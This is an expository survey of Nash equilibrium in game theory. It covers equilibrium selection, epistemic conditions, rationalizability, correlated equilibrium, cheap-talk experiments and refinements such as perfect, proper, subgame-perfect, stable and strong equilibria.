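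The argument also compares a player's strategies while holding the other players' strategies at the predicted ones. Some philosophers have questioned this for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They reason that the two suspects are in the same position, so if both are rational they will make the same choice. Since mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, each should cooperate. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, reply that this treats a conclusion as an assumption. Both suspects will do the same thing, because both will defect. But a suspect who considers departing from the prediction is considering a case in which the prediction about him is false, so he cannot go on assuming that the other will match him.

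Another argument for cooperating, which Sugden traces to Immanuel Kant, is that a rational person follows only rules that he could want everyone to follow. Neither suspect would want everyone to defect. This argument replaces Nash's starting assumption, that a rational player chooses whatever best serves his own preferences, without finding a fault in Nash's reasoning.

### Choosing among several equilibria

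A game with several equilibria has several self-enforcing predictions. Example 5 of Nash's 1951 paper has pure equilibria at (a, α), which the column player prefers, and at (b, β), which the row player prefers. A player who is sure of either prediction will follow it. Nash's argument rules out (a, β) as a prediction but does not decide between (a, α) and (b, β). A theory that meets the uniqueness requirement therefore needs a rule for selecting one equilibrium in every game.

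John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed such a theory in 1988. One of its main tools is risk dominance, which multiplies the players' losses from deviating from each equilibrium and compares the products. The product is 5 × 6 = 30 at (a, α) and 3 × 2 = 6 at (b, β), so (a, α), which has the larger product, risk-dominates (b, β).

Harsanyi and Selten multiply the losses because the units of utility are arbitrary, and changing them does not change which product is larger. If all the column player's payoffs were ten times larger, the products would be 300 and 60, and the ranking would stay the same. If the losses were added instead, changing one player's units could change the ranking.

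Risk dominance also measures how confident the players must be in one another. The row player should choose a if the probability of α is above 3/8, and the column player should choose α if the probability of a is above 1/4. For (b, β), the thresholds are 5/8 and 3/4. In any game with two players, two strategies each and two strict equilibria, the equilibrium with the larger product is the one whose two thresholds have the smaller sum. Here the sums are 5/8 for (a, α) and 11/8 for (b, β).

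Harsanyi and Selten wanted their rule to reproduce a result of Nash's on bargaining. Suppose two people each demand a share of something. If the demands are compatible, each person gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. Any pair of demands that exactly uses up what is available is an equilibrium, since a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. Nash proposed to choose among these equilibria by "studying their relative stabilities". He made the game slightly uncertain, so that demands a little too large would still have some chance of being compatible, and then let the uncertainty shrink to zero. Only the equilibrium with the largest product of the two players' gains had to be close to an equilibrium of every such game.

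In Aumann's version of the Stag Hunt, risk dominance conflicts with the hunters' common interest. Each hunter loses 1 by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium and 7 by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium. The products of the two hunters' losses are 1 and 49, so the hare equilibrium risk-dominates. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, where each gets 9 instead of 7. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone, so their full theory selects the stag equilibrium. Harsanyi argued in 1995 that game theorists should not simply assume this priority.

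van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, also doubt it. They say that to suppose players will find the equilibrium that is best for all of them comes close to assuming that the group is rational, when the theory ought to start from individuals. They describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and is better for both than declining. But accepting pays only if the other person accepts with probability above 0.9, and van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

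Carlsson and van Damme had earlier derived risk dominance from small doubts about the payoffs. Suppose two hunters each get 1 if both go after a stag, a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0, and a hare is worth x. Each hunter estimates x with a small error. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 takes the hare whatever the other does. If his estimate is slightly below 1, the other hunter's estimate is almost as likely as not to be above 1, so the stag is worth little more than ½ to him and he takes the hare too. The same reasoning then applies to successively lower estimates, down to ½. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 goes for the stag whatever the other does, and similar reasoning extends this choice to estimates up to ½. So the hunters take the hare when x is above ½ and go for the stag when it is below ½, as risk dominance predicts.

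These methods stop agreeing when there are more than two players. Suppose every hunter must join in to bring down the stag. Under a rule by Werner Güth, which also compares products of losses, the hunters should choose the stag whenever x is below ½, however many there are. Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance, each hunter expects every other hunter to go for the stag with probability 1 − x, independently. With n hunters, the stag is then worth (1 − x)^(n−1), and it is the better choice only when x is below 0.38 for three hunters and 0.18 for ten. Harsanyi and Selten's answer seems more sensible, since a hunt is riskier when more people can spoil it. But a selection theory meant to give players a unique prediction is of little use if they do not know which theory the others have adopted.

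### What the players need to know

Nash's argument assumes that each player knows what to expect of the others. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much knowledge is enough for equilibrium. They call a player rational if he maximises his expected payoff given his beliefs, and say he knows something if he gives it probability 1. A fact is mutually known if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end.

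If every player is rational and knows his own payoffs and the strategies the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. No player needs to know the others' payoffs, that the others are rational, or that they know his choice. But this condition assumes that players know one another's choices, which is most of what a theory of play is supposed to explain.

Aumann and Brandenburger's main results assume that players know each other's beliefs rather than each other's choices. A player's conjecture is his probability distribution over the other players' pure strategies. On this view, each player picks a definite strategy without needing to randomise, and the row player's mixed strategy describes the column player's uncertainty about what the row player will do. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger prove that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are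 mutually known, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, suppose the column player's conjecture gives positive probability to some strategy of the row player. She knows his payoffs and his conjecture, and knows that he is rational, so that strategy must be a best reply to his conjecture. The same reasoning applies to the strategies he expects from her. Every strategy with positive probability in one conjecture is therefore a best reply to the other, and by the indifference rule the pair of conjectures is an equilibrium.

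Suppose that in Sugden's version of Matching Pennies, the row player thinks the column player is equally likely to show heads or tails, and she knows he thinks this. She can work out that he will show heads, because his expected payoff is 1 from heads and ½ from tails. She will then show tails. If he knows that she expects heads, he can work out that she will show tails, so he can no longer think that heads and tails are equally likely. The reasoning leaves both conjectures unchanged only when each player thinks the other will show heads with probability 1/3.

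The theorem concerns players' conjectures rather than their choices, so players whose conjectures are in equilibrium may still choose strategies that are not best replies to each other. In Example 5, if the conjectures match the mixed equilibrium, both players are indifferent between their two strategies and may end up at (a, β), with payoffs of −1 and −4.

Many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had written that equilibrium depends on common knowledge of some kind. The two-player theorem does not require it, but it does require each player to know what the other thinks. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a case in which this is plausible. A woman buying a car knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. They add that they do not "want to make too much of it".

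Games with three or more players need stronger conditions, partly because two players may disagree about what a third will do. Aumann and Brandenburger also assume a common prior, which means that the players would all assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. They prove that, under this assumption, if the payoffs and the players' rationality are mutually known and the conjectures are common knowledge, then the other players all hold the same conjecture about each player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

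One of their examples shows why the common prior matters. Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies, in which Rowena wins 1 if the coins match and Colin wins 1 if they differ. A third player, Matt, chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, independently. The bet is then worth 1.5 on average, so Matt takes the sure 2.

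Now suppose that Matt thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, while Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is worth 2.25 to Matt, so he takes it, and Rowena and Colin expect him to. All three are rational, and all of this can be common knowledge. Matt also thinks that each coin, taken separately, is equally likely to show either side, so the players agree about what each individual will do. Yet the profile made from these shared beliefs is not an equilibrium, because Matt's bet is a bad one if the coins are independent. Matt thinks the coins tend to match and Rowena and Colin do not, and players with a common prior could not disagree in this way once their conjectures were common knowledge.

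A common prior alone does not guarantee equilibrium. In another of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, the same three players have a common prior and know one another's conjectures, but the conjectures are not common knowledge, and Matt again takes the bet. The example can be extended so that the players know that they know the conjectures, and so on for any finite number of steps, without restoring the equilibrium.

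Sugden objects to the common prior itself. Several beliefs may be compatible with the same evidence, so two people with the same information need not hold the same belief, even if the evidence cannot force them to hold different ones. Sugden argues that assuming there is always exactly one rational belief is as much an act of faith as assuming that every game has exactly one rational solution. Dekel and Gul say that requiring players to know one another's conjectures raises "some doubts" about Nash equilibrium with two players, and that the combination of conditions for more players raises "serious doubts". However, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident or through experience.

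### Rationalizability

Suppose the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, but the players do not know one another's conjectures. In 1984, B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what the players can conclude in this case. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others' strategies, where that belief gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves best replies to some such belief, and so on. To find the rationalizable strategies, one removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief, then removes those that are not best replies to any belief about the remaining strategies, and repeats this until no more can be removed.

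In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defecting survives, because cooperating is never a best reply. Cournot's proprietors need more steps. The first step rules out selling more than 6, which is never a best reply, whatever a proprietor believes about the rival. The second rules out selling less than 3, which is never a best reply to a rival who sells at most 6. The next two steps lower the upper limit to 4.5 and raise the lower limit to 3.75, the same numbers that Cournot obtained when he had the proprietors reply to each other in turn. Only 4 survives every step. Here common knowledge of rationality is enough for the players to reach the equilibrium, without a theory that names it in advance.

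In most of the games described so far, including the Stag Hunt, Hawk–Dove, Example 5 and Rock–Paper–Scissors, every strategy is rationalizable. In the Stag Hunt, one hunter may go for the stag because he expects the other to do so, while the other takes a hare because he expects the first to take a hare. Both are rational, and each can explain the other's expected choice as rational too, but both expectations are wrong and the stag hunter gets 0. A pure Nash equilibrium adds to common knowledge of rationality the condition that every player's expectation is correct.

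Van Damme derives rationalizability from Nash's argument by dropping the requirement of uniqueness. Suppose a theory permits several pure strategies for each player, and players may hold any belief about which permitted strategies the others will choose. For the theory to be self-enforcing, every permitted strategy must be a best reply to at least one of these beliefs. The rationalizable strategies are the largest set that meets this condition. Such a theory can be correct and self-enforcing while permitting every strategy, as it does in the Stag Hunt. Players still have to form definite beliefs about one another, and Sugden points out that the theory gives them no basis for those beliefs.

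### Correlated equilibrium

Players' expectations may agree because the players have all seen the same thing. Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which he introduced in 1974, describes such cases. Suppose that a chance device draws a pure-strategy profile s with probability μ(s) and informs each player only of his own part in it. The distribution μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every strategy s_i that the device might recommend to i, and every alternative t_i,

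Σ μ(s_i, s_-i) [u_i(s_i, s_-i) − u_i(t_i, s_-i)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the others' pure strategies s_-i. A player who hears his recommendation updates his beliefs about what the device has recommended to the others, and he must not gain by doing something else if the others follow their recommendations. This is the deviation inequality with one change, which is that the others' strategies may now depend on the same chance event as his own.

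Suppose the two animals in Hawk–Dove both watch a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first plays hawk and the second plays dove, and if it lands tails, they swap roles. Either way they play one of the game's pure Nash equilibria, so an animal that did the opposite while the other followed the coin would get 1 less. Each has an expected payoff of 1, compared with ½ in the mixed Nash equilibrium, because the coin prevents the fights that happen a quarter of the time in that equilibrium. No arrangement could give both animals more than 1, since the prize is worth only 2.

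The players need not see the same signal. Suppose the device chooses with equal probability among (hawk, dove), (dove, hawk) and (dove, dove), and shows each animal only its own role. An animal assigned hawk knows that the other is a dove and has no reason to switch. An animal assigned dove considers the other equally likely to be a hawk or a dove. Its expected payoff is ½(0) + ½(1) = ½ from playing dove and ½(−1) + ½(2) = ½ from playing hawk, so it cannot gain by switching. In this correlated equilibrium, two doves meet a third of the time, although (dove, dove) is not a Nash equilibrium.

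Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the device draws each player's action independently. The inequalities for correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities μ(s), whereas those for Nash equilibrium contain products of different players' probabilities. A computer can therefore find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time from a game's payoff table, but finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

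In 1987 Aumann proved that if players have a common prior and are rational whatever information they receive, the distribution of their choices is a correlated equilibrium. The correlating device can be anything the players observe or think that affects what they do, not just a real coin. Dekel and Gul report that when rational players' priors may differ, the strategies they might choose are exactly the rationalizable ones. The difference between correlated equilibrium and rationalizability is therefore the common prior.

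Sugden finds the result surprising in his Matching Pennies game when the two players' information is independent. The row player is indifferent between heads and tails, so the information that leads him to show heads can be little more than an impulse. Yet common knowledge of rationality and a common prior together imply that both players believe this impulse has a probability of exactly 1/3. Sugden does not dispute the logic, but he doubts that the assumptions are true because they imply something about the players' psychology that nobody has observed.

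### Promises before the hunt

Players could form correct expectations by talking to each other, which seems easier than using a chance device. If two hunters agree to go after the stag, and each expects the other to keep the agreement, neither gains by breaking it. But in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the source of the payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0, Aumann argued that the agreement gives neither hunter a reason to expect the other to keep it.

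Each hunter wants the other to go after the stag, whatever he plans to do himself. A hunter who goes after the stag gets 9 if the other joins him and 0 otherwise. A hunter who takes a hare gets 8 if the other goes after the stag and 7 if the other also takes a hare. So a hunter has the same reason to promise to hunt the stag whether or not he intends to keep the promise. The other hunter knows this and learns nothing from the promise. If he already thought the chance of the first hunter going after the stag was below 7/8, he still thinks so, and he takes a hare.

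This objection leaves the deviation inequality untouched, since (stag, stag) is still a strict equilibrium. Aumann questioned whether an agreement can create that expectation.

Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if a hunter first decides what to do and then what to say, but less clear if he speaks first. A hunter who has not yet decided, and who thinks the other will believe his promise to hunt the stag, does best to keep it, since he gets 9 with the stag and 8 with a hare. Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's argument in 1996 but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

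Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the argument with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. In each session, 20 people played ten rounds by computer, facing a different opponent each time. In half of the sessions, both players announced an intended choice before playing, by completing the sentence "I intend to choose". The experimenters told them that the announcement was not binding. In all sessions, players earned £1 for every 1,400 points.

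They compared two games and later added a third. In all three, Red corresponds to the stag and Blue to the hare. The table shows the points a player earned in each case.

| Player's choice | Opponent's choice | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Red | Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | Red | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Blue | Blue | 800 | 700 | 900 |

In Game I, a player who intends to choose Blue earns 800 whatever the opponent does, so he has nothing to gain by misleading the opponent. In Game II, such a player earns 200 more if he persuades the opponent to choose Red, so Aumann's argument applies. Each game had 200 pairings without announcements and 200 with them.

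| | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Red, without announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both chose Red, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Pairs in which both announced Red | 148 | 130 |
| Pairs in which both then chose Red | 137 | 32 |

More than 80% of announcements in each game were Red. After both players had announced Red, 96% of choices were Red in Game I, but only 50% were in Game II. Most of the people in Game I who announced Red and then chose Blue had just seen their opponent announce Blue. In Game II, this was true of only 26% of those who announced Red and then chose Blue.

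In Game II, against an opponent who chooses Red half the time, Red has an expected value of about 500 points and Blue about 800. An agreement on Red was therefore not self-enforcing in practice, because people who had correct expectations about their opponents did better by breaking it.

The results do not support the stronger claim that promises carry no information. In Game II, the share of Red choices rose from 19% without announcements to 42% with them, and people chose Red more often when both had announced it than after any other pair of announcements. But the share of pairs in which one player chose Red and the other Blue also rose, from 27% to 47%, because announcements persuaded some people to choose Red without persuading enough of their opponents.

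Red was also slightly riskier in Game II than in Game I, which may have affected the comparison. A player should choose Red in Game I if the probability that the opponent will choose Red is above 0.8, but in Game II it must be above 0.875, the same threshold as in Aumann's Stag Hunt. This difference probably explains little of the result, since people chose Red about equally often in the two games when they could not make announcements.

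In Game III, a player who intends to choose Blue wants the opponent to choose Blue as well, so players have a positive reason to be truthful. Clark and colleagues ran two more sessions with this game. Players kept 21 of 22 agreements on Blue and 18 of 25 agreements on Red. But only about half of the announcements were Red, and play settled on the Blue equilibrium, where each player earned 900, rather than the Red equilibrium, where each would have earned 1000.

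Communication worked better in Charness's experiment on Aumann's Stag Hunt. Only one player in each pair sent a message, and Charness varied whether that player sent it before or after choosing an action. When the message came first, most senders did what they had said they would and most pairs reached the stag equilibrium, even though Aumann's argument applied to them. Messages helped much less when the sender had already chosen, which is the case in which Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling.

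## Stricter tests: ties, mistakes, empty threats and joint deviations

Aumann doubted that the hunters would trust each other, but the stag agreement easily satisfies the deviation inequality. For some other profiles, the problem is that the inequality is too weak to exclude them. A profile can satisfy it even if a player could switch strategies without losing anything. The inequality also leaves out mistakes, what players would do in situations that the equilibrium avoids, and deviations by several players at once. Game theorists have responded with refinements, which are extra conditions that rule out some Nash equilibria. They have also tried to show that ties are less of a problem than they look.

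### Ties and small private differences

Sugden's version of Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, in which each player shows heads with probability 1/3, but neither player has a reason to stick to that probability. According to van Damme, a player randomises only to keep the other player in equilibrium, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to do that.

Harsanyi proposed an answer in 1973. Players never know one another's payoffs exactly, because everyone has small private likes and dislikes that vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose the row player gets an extra payoff r from showing heads and the column player gets an extra c, where each extra is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. Each player knows their own extra but only the range of the other's. Let p be the probability the column player assigns to the row player showing heads, and let q be the probability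 the row player assigns to the column player showing heads.

The row player expects 2q + r from heads and 1 − q from tails, so he shows heads when r is above 1 − 3q. The column player expects 1 − p + c from heads and 2p from tails, so she shows heads when c is above 3p − 1. The probabilities of such values of r and c are

p = (0.1 − (1 − 3q)) / 0.2 = 15q − 4.5 and q = (0.1 − (3p − 1)) / 0.2 = 5.5 − 15p.

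The solution is p ≈ 0.345 and q ≈ 0.323. The row player shows heads when r is above 0.031, and the column player when c is above 0.035. Neither randomises, and each strictly prefers their choice unless their extra falls exactly on the threshold, which has probability zero. But an opponent who cannot see the extras faces heads about a third of the time. If the extras lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the probabilities are 0.334 and 0.332, and both approach 1/3 as the range shrinks to zero.

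Harsanyi proved that this works for every regular equilibrium. Regularity is a technical condition that all the equilibria of almost all games meet. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) mentions a small error in the proof, which van Damme later corrected. Harsanyi's account partly answers Sugden's doubt about impulses with a probability of exactly 1/3, because the impulses come from real differences in payoff and the thresholds determine how often each one leads to heads.

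The theorem does not show how the players find the right thresholds, and small errors about them can greatly change how they play. If the row player thinks that q is 0.37 rather than 0.323, he shows heads whatever his r. By comparison, the row player in Nash's Example 5 keeps playing a as long as he gives α a probability above 3/8. Harsanyi's shocks remove the ties at a mixed equilibrium, but they do not make it as robust to mistaken beliefs as a strict equilibrium.

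The shocks must also be private and independent. In Carlsson and van Damme's Stag Hunt, both hunters made noisy estimates of one shared quantity, the value of a hare, and that kind of uncertainty eliminated even some strict equilibria.

### Mistakes

Example 6 in Nash's 1951 paper is a very simple game in which one equilibrium looks wrong.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

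The profile (b, β) satisfies the inequality, since a player who deviates alone still gets 0. Nash called it unstable without explaining why, but a small chance of a mistake is enough to make a player switch. Suppose the column player intends β but plays α by mistake with probability δ. The row player then expects δ from a and 0 from b, so a is better for any δ above 0. The same holds for the column player. At (a, α), a is the row player's better choice unless the column player is certain to play β.

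The equilibrium (b, β) does not survive Harsanyi's shocks. If the row player were sure of β, the small private shocks to his payoffs would lead him to choose a about half the time, and the column player would then prefer α. Harsanyi's theorem applies to regular equilibria, which are all quasi-strict. It does not cover (b, β), because a is also a best reply to β and the row player never uses it.

Strategy a weakly dominates b, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. One could simply forbid weakly dominated strategies, but Selten found a more general test. Suppose each player's hand trembles, so that someone who intends the mixed strategy s_i in fact plays

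(1 − ε)s_i + εσ_i,

where ε is small and σ_i gives every pure strategy some positive probability. Selten called a profile a perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the ε's shrink to zero. Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 4*, summarises the idea as treating full rationality as the limit of bounded rationality. An equivalent test for a payoff table is to look for a sequence of profiles that use every pure strategy, that approach s, and against each of which every s_i is a best reply.

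Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. In a game written as a payoff table, a perfect equilibrium never contains a weakly dominated strategy, and with two players every equilibrium without such strategies is perfect. With three or more players, avoiding weakly dominated strategies is not enough, because the same pattern of mistakes has to justify every player's strategy.

Awkwardly, adding a useless strategy can make a bad equilibrium pass the test. For example, suppose each player in Example 6 has a third strategy that gives its user a payoff of −3 whatever the other does.

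| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −2, −3 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −3 |
| c | −3, −2 | −3, −1 | −3, −3 |

Nobody would choose c or γ on purpose, but suppose the column player intends β and plays α by mistake with probability δ and γ by mistake with probability η. Then a yields δ − 2η and b yields −η, so b is better whenever η is larger than δ. Since the definition allows any pattern of mistakes, (b, β) is now perfect.

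Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, dealt with this by restricting the mistakes, since people presumably take more care to avoid those that lower their payoff more. In an ε-proper profile, every pure strategy has positive probability, and if one strategy yields a player less than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. Near (b, β), a slip to γ lowers the column player's payoff by about 3 and a slip to α barely lowers it, so η must be far smaller than δ. The row player then prefers a, so (b, β) is not proper. Myerson showed that every game has a proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect.

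The weak point of proper equilibrium is its psychological assumption that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) criticizes the definition for not justifying this assumption. A careful player may well make fewer costly mistakes, but a tired one can make any mistake.

### Empty threats

Suppose that in Example 5 the row player chooses a or b first, and the column player sees this choice before choosing α or β. The payoffs are still 1 and 2 at (a, α), 2 and 1 at (b, β), −1 and −4 at (a, β), and −4 and −1 at (b, α). A strategy for the column player is now a plan with a reply to each of the row player's choices.

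The column player, who prefers (a, α), announces that he will play α whatever the row player does. If she believes him, she expects 1 from a and −4 from b, so she chooses a. The column player then gets 2, the most he can get, so he has no reason to change his plan. The profile is a Nash equilibrium. But if the row player did choose b, the column player would get −1 from α and 1 from β, so carrying out the threat would leave him 2 worse off.

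The inequality misses this because it tests each plan only against the plans the others follow. At the equilibrium the row player never chooses b, so the plan's reply to b doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Hillas and Kohlberg credit Selten with seeing that two unreasonable beliefs can support each other. She believes the threat, so a is her best reply, and the threat doesn't lower his expected payoff because he believes she will choose a.

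Selten's 1965 remedy was to apply the equilibrium test at later points in the game too. A subgame is a part of the game that starts from a single point and can be treated as a game itself. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile whose strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After b, the only equilibrium choice is β, and after a, it is α. The row player therefore chooses b, which yields 2, over a, which yields 1. This method of working from the end of a game to its beginning is called backward induction.

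A trivial change to a game can remove a subgame. Suppose the row player can choose b with her left hand or her right, and the column player sees b but not the hand. He then does not know which of two points he has reached, so his decision after b no longer starts a subgame, and the threat to play α passes Selten's test again. van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, makes the same point with a similar game.

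This is one reason to allow for trembles, or mistakes. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, admitted that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature and renamed the older concept "subgame perfect". In the new definition, players may err at every decision, so play reaches every part of the game with some probability. If the row player sometimes chooses b by mistake, with either hand, the column player loses something by planning to answer with α, so that plan can't be part of a perfect equilibrium.

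David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium, from 1982, reaches nearly the same results by specifying what players believe about where they are in the game whenever they have to move. According to van Damme, a proper equilibrium of a payoff table gives the outcome of a sequential equilibrium, whatever order of moves could have produced the table.

Backward induction has a drawback, which Selten himself pointed out in 1978. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 3. If the rival opens, the chain can give in, which yields 3 for the rival and 1 for the chain, or start a price war, which yields 0 for both. In the last town the chain will give in, since there are no later rivals to deter. The last rival knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not keep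 it out, and the chain gives in there as well. By the same reasoning, every rival opens and the chain always gives in, earning 20 in total.

Most people would rather fight. If three early price wars frightened off the other seventeen rivals, the chain would earn 51. Selten accepted the logic but concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance to how people behave. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, thought the fault lay in the model, and they allowed a tiny probability that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, to look like one that enjoys it, and the rivals stay out while many towns remain.

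A deeper objection concerns what players should believe after a surprise. Suppose two players take turns to take or leave the money on a table, which starts at $1 and doubles each time a player leaves it. Player 1 moves in the first and third rounds, and player 2 in the second. If nobody takes the money, each gets $3. Player 1 would take the $4 in the third round, so player 2 should take the $2 in the second, and player 1 should take the $1 in the first.

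But if player 1 leaves the dollar, player 2 has seen her make a move that backward induction rules out for a rational player. He may reasonably wonder whether she will also leave the $4. If he thinks the probability is above 2/3, he should leave the $2, because his expected payoff from leaving it is three times that probability. And if player 1 thinks the probability that he will reason this way is above 1/4, she should leave the first dollar for a chance at the $4.

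Philip Reny and Ken Binmore have raised objections of this kind. Subgame perfection requires everyone to expect rational play from now on, whatever has happened so far, but it is not obvious why a player should keep believing that another is rational after seeing evidence against it.

Hillas and Kohlberg defend a modified version. They think that players who are sure of one another's rationality should give up that belief only when the evidence forces them to. To test an equilibrium, they suppose that a rational player has deviated and look at the self-enforcing ways play could continue. The equilibrium fails if all of them reward the deviator. Otherwise it stands, and the theory need not settle exactly what would happen after the deviation. The threat to play α fails this test because the only sensible reply to b is β, and the row player gains by it. Taking the first dollar passes because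 player 1 would get nothing by leaving it if player 2 then took the $2.

### Robustness to every kind of mistake

In refinements based on trembles, players interpret every unexpected move as an accident, but some moves look deliberate. Van Damme describes a game in which player 1 can either end the game, with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, or play on. If player 1 plays on, both players choose at the same time.

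| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium player 1 takes the 2, because both players expect (bottom, right) if she plays on. This equilibrium is subgame perfect and even proper. If player 2 would play right, player 1 loses less by mistakenly playing bottom than by mistakenly playing top, so player 2 may consider bottom the much more likely mistake and plan to play right.

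Yet a player who gives up a sure 2 cannot be planning to play bottom, which yields at most 1. She must be hoping for the 3, so player 2 should conclude that she will play top and choose left. She then gains by playing on. This reasoning is called forward induction. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast it with backward induction, which makes sense if past surprises were mistakes. Under forward induction, players look for a rational explanation of those surprises wherever one exists.

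Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens tried in 1986 to capture both ideas. A perfect equilibrium has to survive only one pattern of small mistakes, which the theorist can choose, but Kohlberg and Mertens required robustness to all of them. They called a closed set of equilibria stable if every version of the game with small enough mistakes, in whatever proportions, has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set within it has the same property.

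In the game above, suppose player 1's mistakes lead to top more than three times as often as to bottom. Player 2 then does best by replying left, and player 1 does better by choosing top than by taking the 2. The game with these mistakes has no equilibrium near the one in which she takes the 2, which means that equilibrium does not belong to any stable set.

Often no single profile passes the test. Suppose player 1 can either take 2 or play on to Matching Pennies, where she wins at most 1 by matching player 2's coin and he wins 1 if the coins differ. She takes the 2, but player 2 still needs a plan in case she plays on by mistake. He should show tails if her mistakes lead mostly to heads, and heads if they lead mostly to tails. No one plan is good against every pattern of mistakes, but the pair of plans "heads" and "tails" always contains a good one.

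The same example shows a fault in the definition. The stable set consists of two separate equilibria and omits the plan of mixing half and half, the only one that forms an equilibrium of the subgame. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted their sets to be connected and to include a backward-induction equilibrium, but their definition guaranteed neither. The fault is more serious in a three-player game that they credit to Faruk Gul. That game has a stable set in which player 3 ends the game at the start, although player 3 plays on in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

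Mertens repaired the definition in 1989 using topology. In the Matching Pennies example, player 2's equilibrium plan can be graphed against the share of player 1's mistakes that lead to heads. The plan is heads when the share is below ½ and tails when it is above. At exactly ½ every mixture is possible, so a vertical line joins the two parts. Roughly speaking, Mertens required a solution to contain enough equilibria for the graph above all small mistakes to be connected, so that it could not be bent away from the middle while its ends stayed in place. His stable sets are connected, consist of perfect equilibria and always include a proper one. In this game the set contains every possible plan for player 2.

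Nash required a rational prediction to be unique, so this is a large concession. The theory predicts that player 1 takes the 2 but leaves open what player 2 would do otherwise. That seems reasonable, since player 2 would have to choose only if player 1 were irrational. In practice, stability is also hard to check directly, because one may have to go through all the games with small mistakes and see how their equilibria connect. Economists usually use known properties of stable sets to rule out every outcome but one. Since every game has a stable set, the remaining outcome must be stable.

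### Deviating together

None of these refinements rules out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is each suspect's best reply whatever the other does, so small mistakes or small payoff changes can't upset this equilibrium. Yet both suspects would gain if they changed together.

In 1959 Aumann defined a condition that takes such changes into account. A strong Nash equilibrium is a profile s* from which no group of players can gain by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay fixed. Formally, for every group S and every joint alternative s_S, at least one member i of S has

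u_i(s*) ≥ u_i(s_S, s*_-S),

where s*_-S denotes the strategies of the players outside S. A group may have only one member, so a strong equilibrium is always a Nash equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has no strong equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only candidate, and the group of two gains by moving to mutual cooperation.

In the Stag Hunt the stag equilibrium is strong and the hare equilibrium is not, since two hare hunters would each gain 2 by switching to stag together. Cournot's equilibrium is not strong either, because both proprietors would earn more if each sold 3 instead of 4. In Hawk–Dove both pure equilibria are strong. Their payoffs add up to 2, the most the two animals can share, so one could gain only at the other's expense. The mixed equilibrium, where each animal gets ½, is not strong, because two doves get 1 each.

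The condition treats a group as able to act on an agreement even when nobody can enforce it. Two suspects who could meet in the corridor might agree to stay silent, but back in their cells each would gain 1 by breaking the agreement. The joint deviation that rules out mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium itself, and it would be odd to reject a profile because of an agreement that nobody has a reason to keep.

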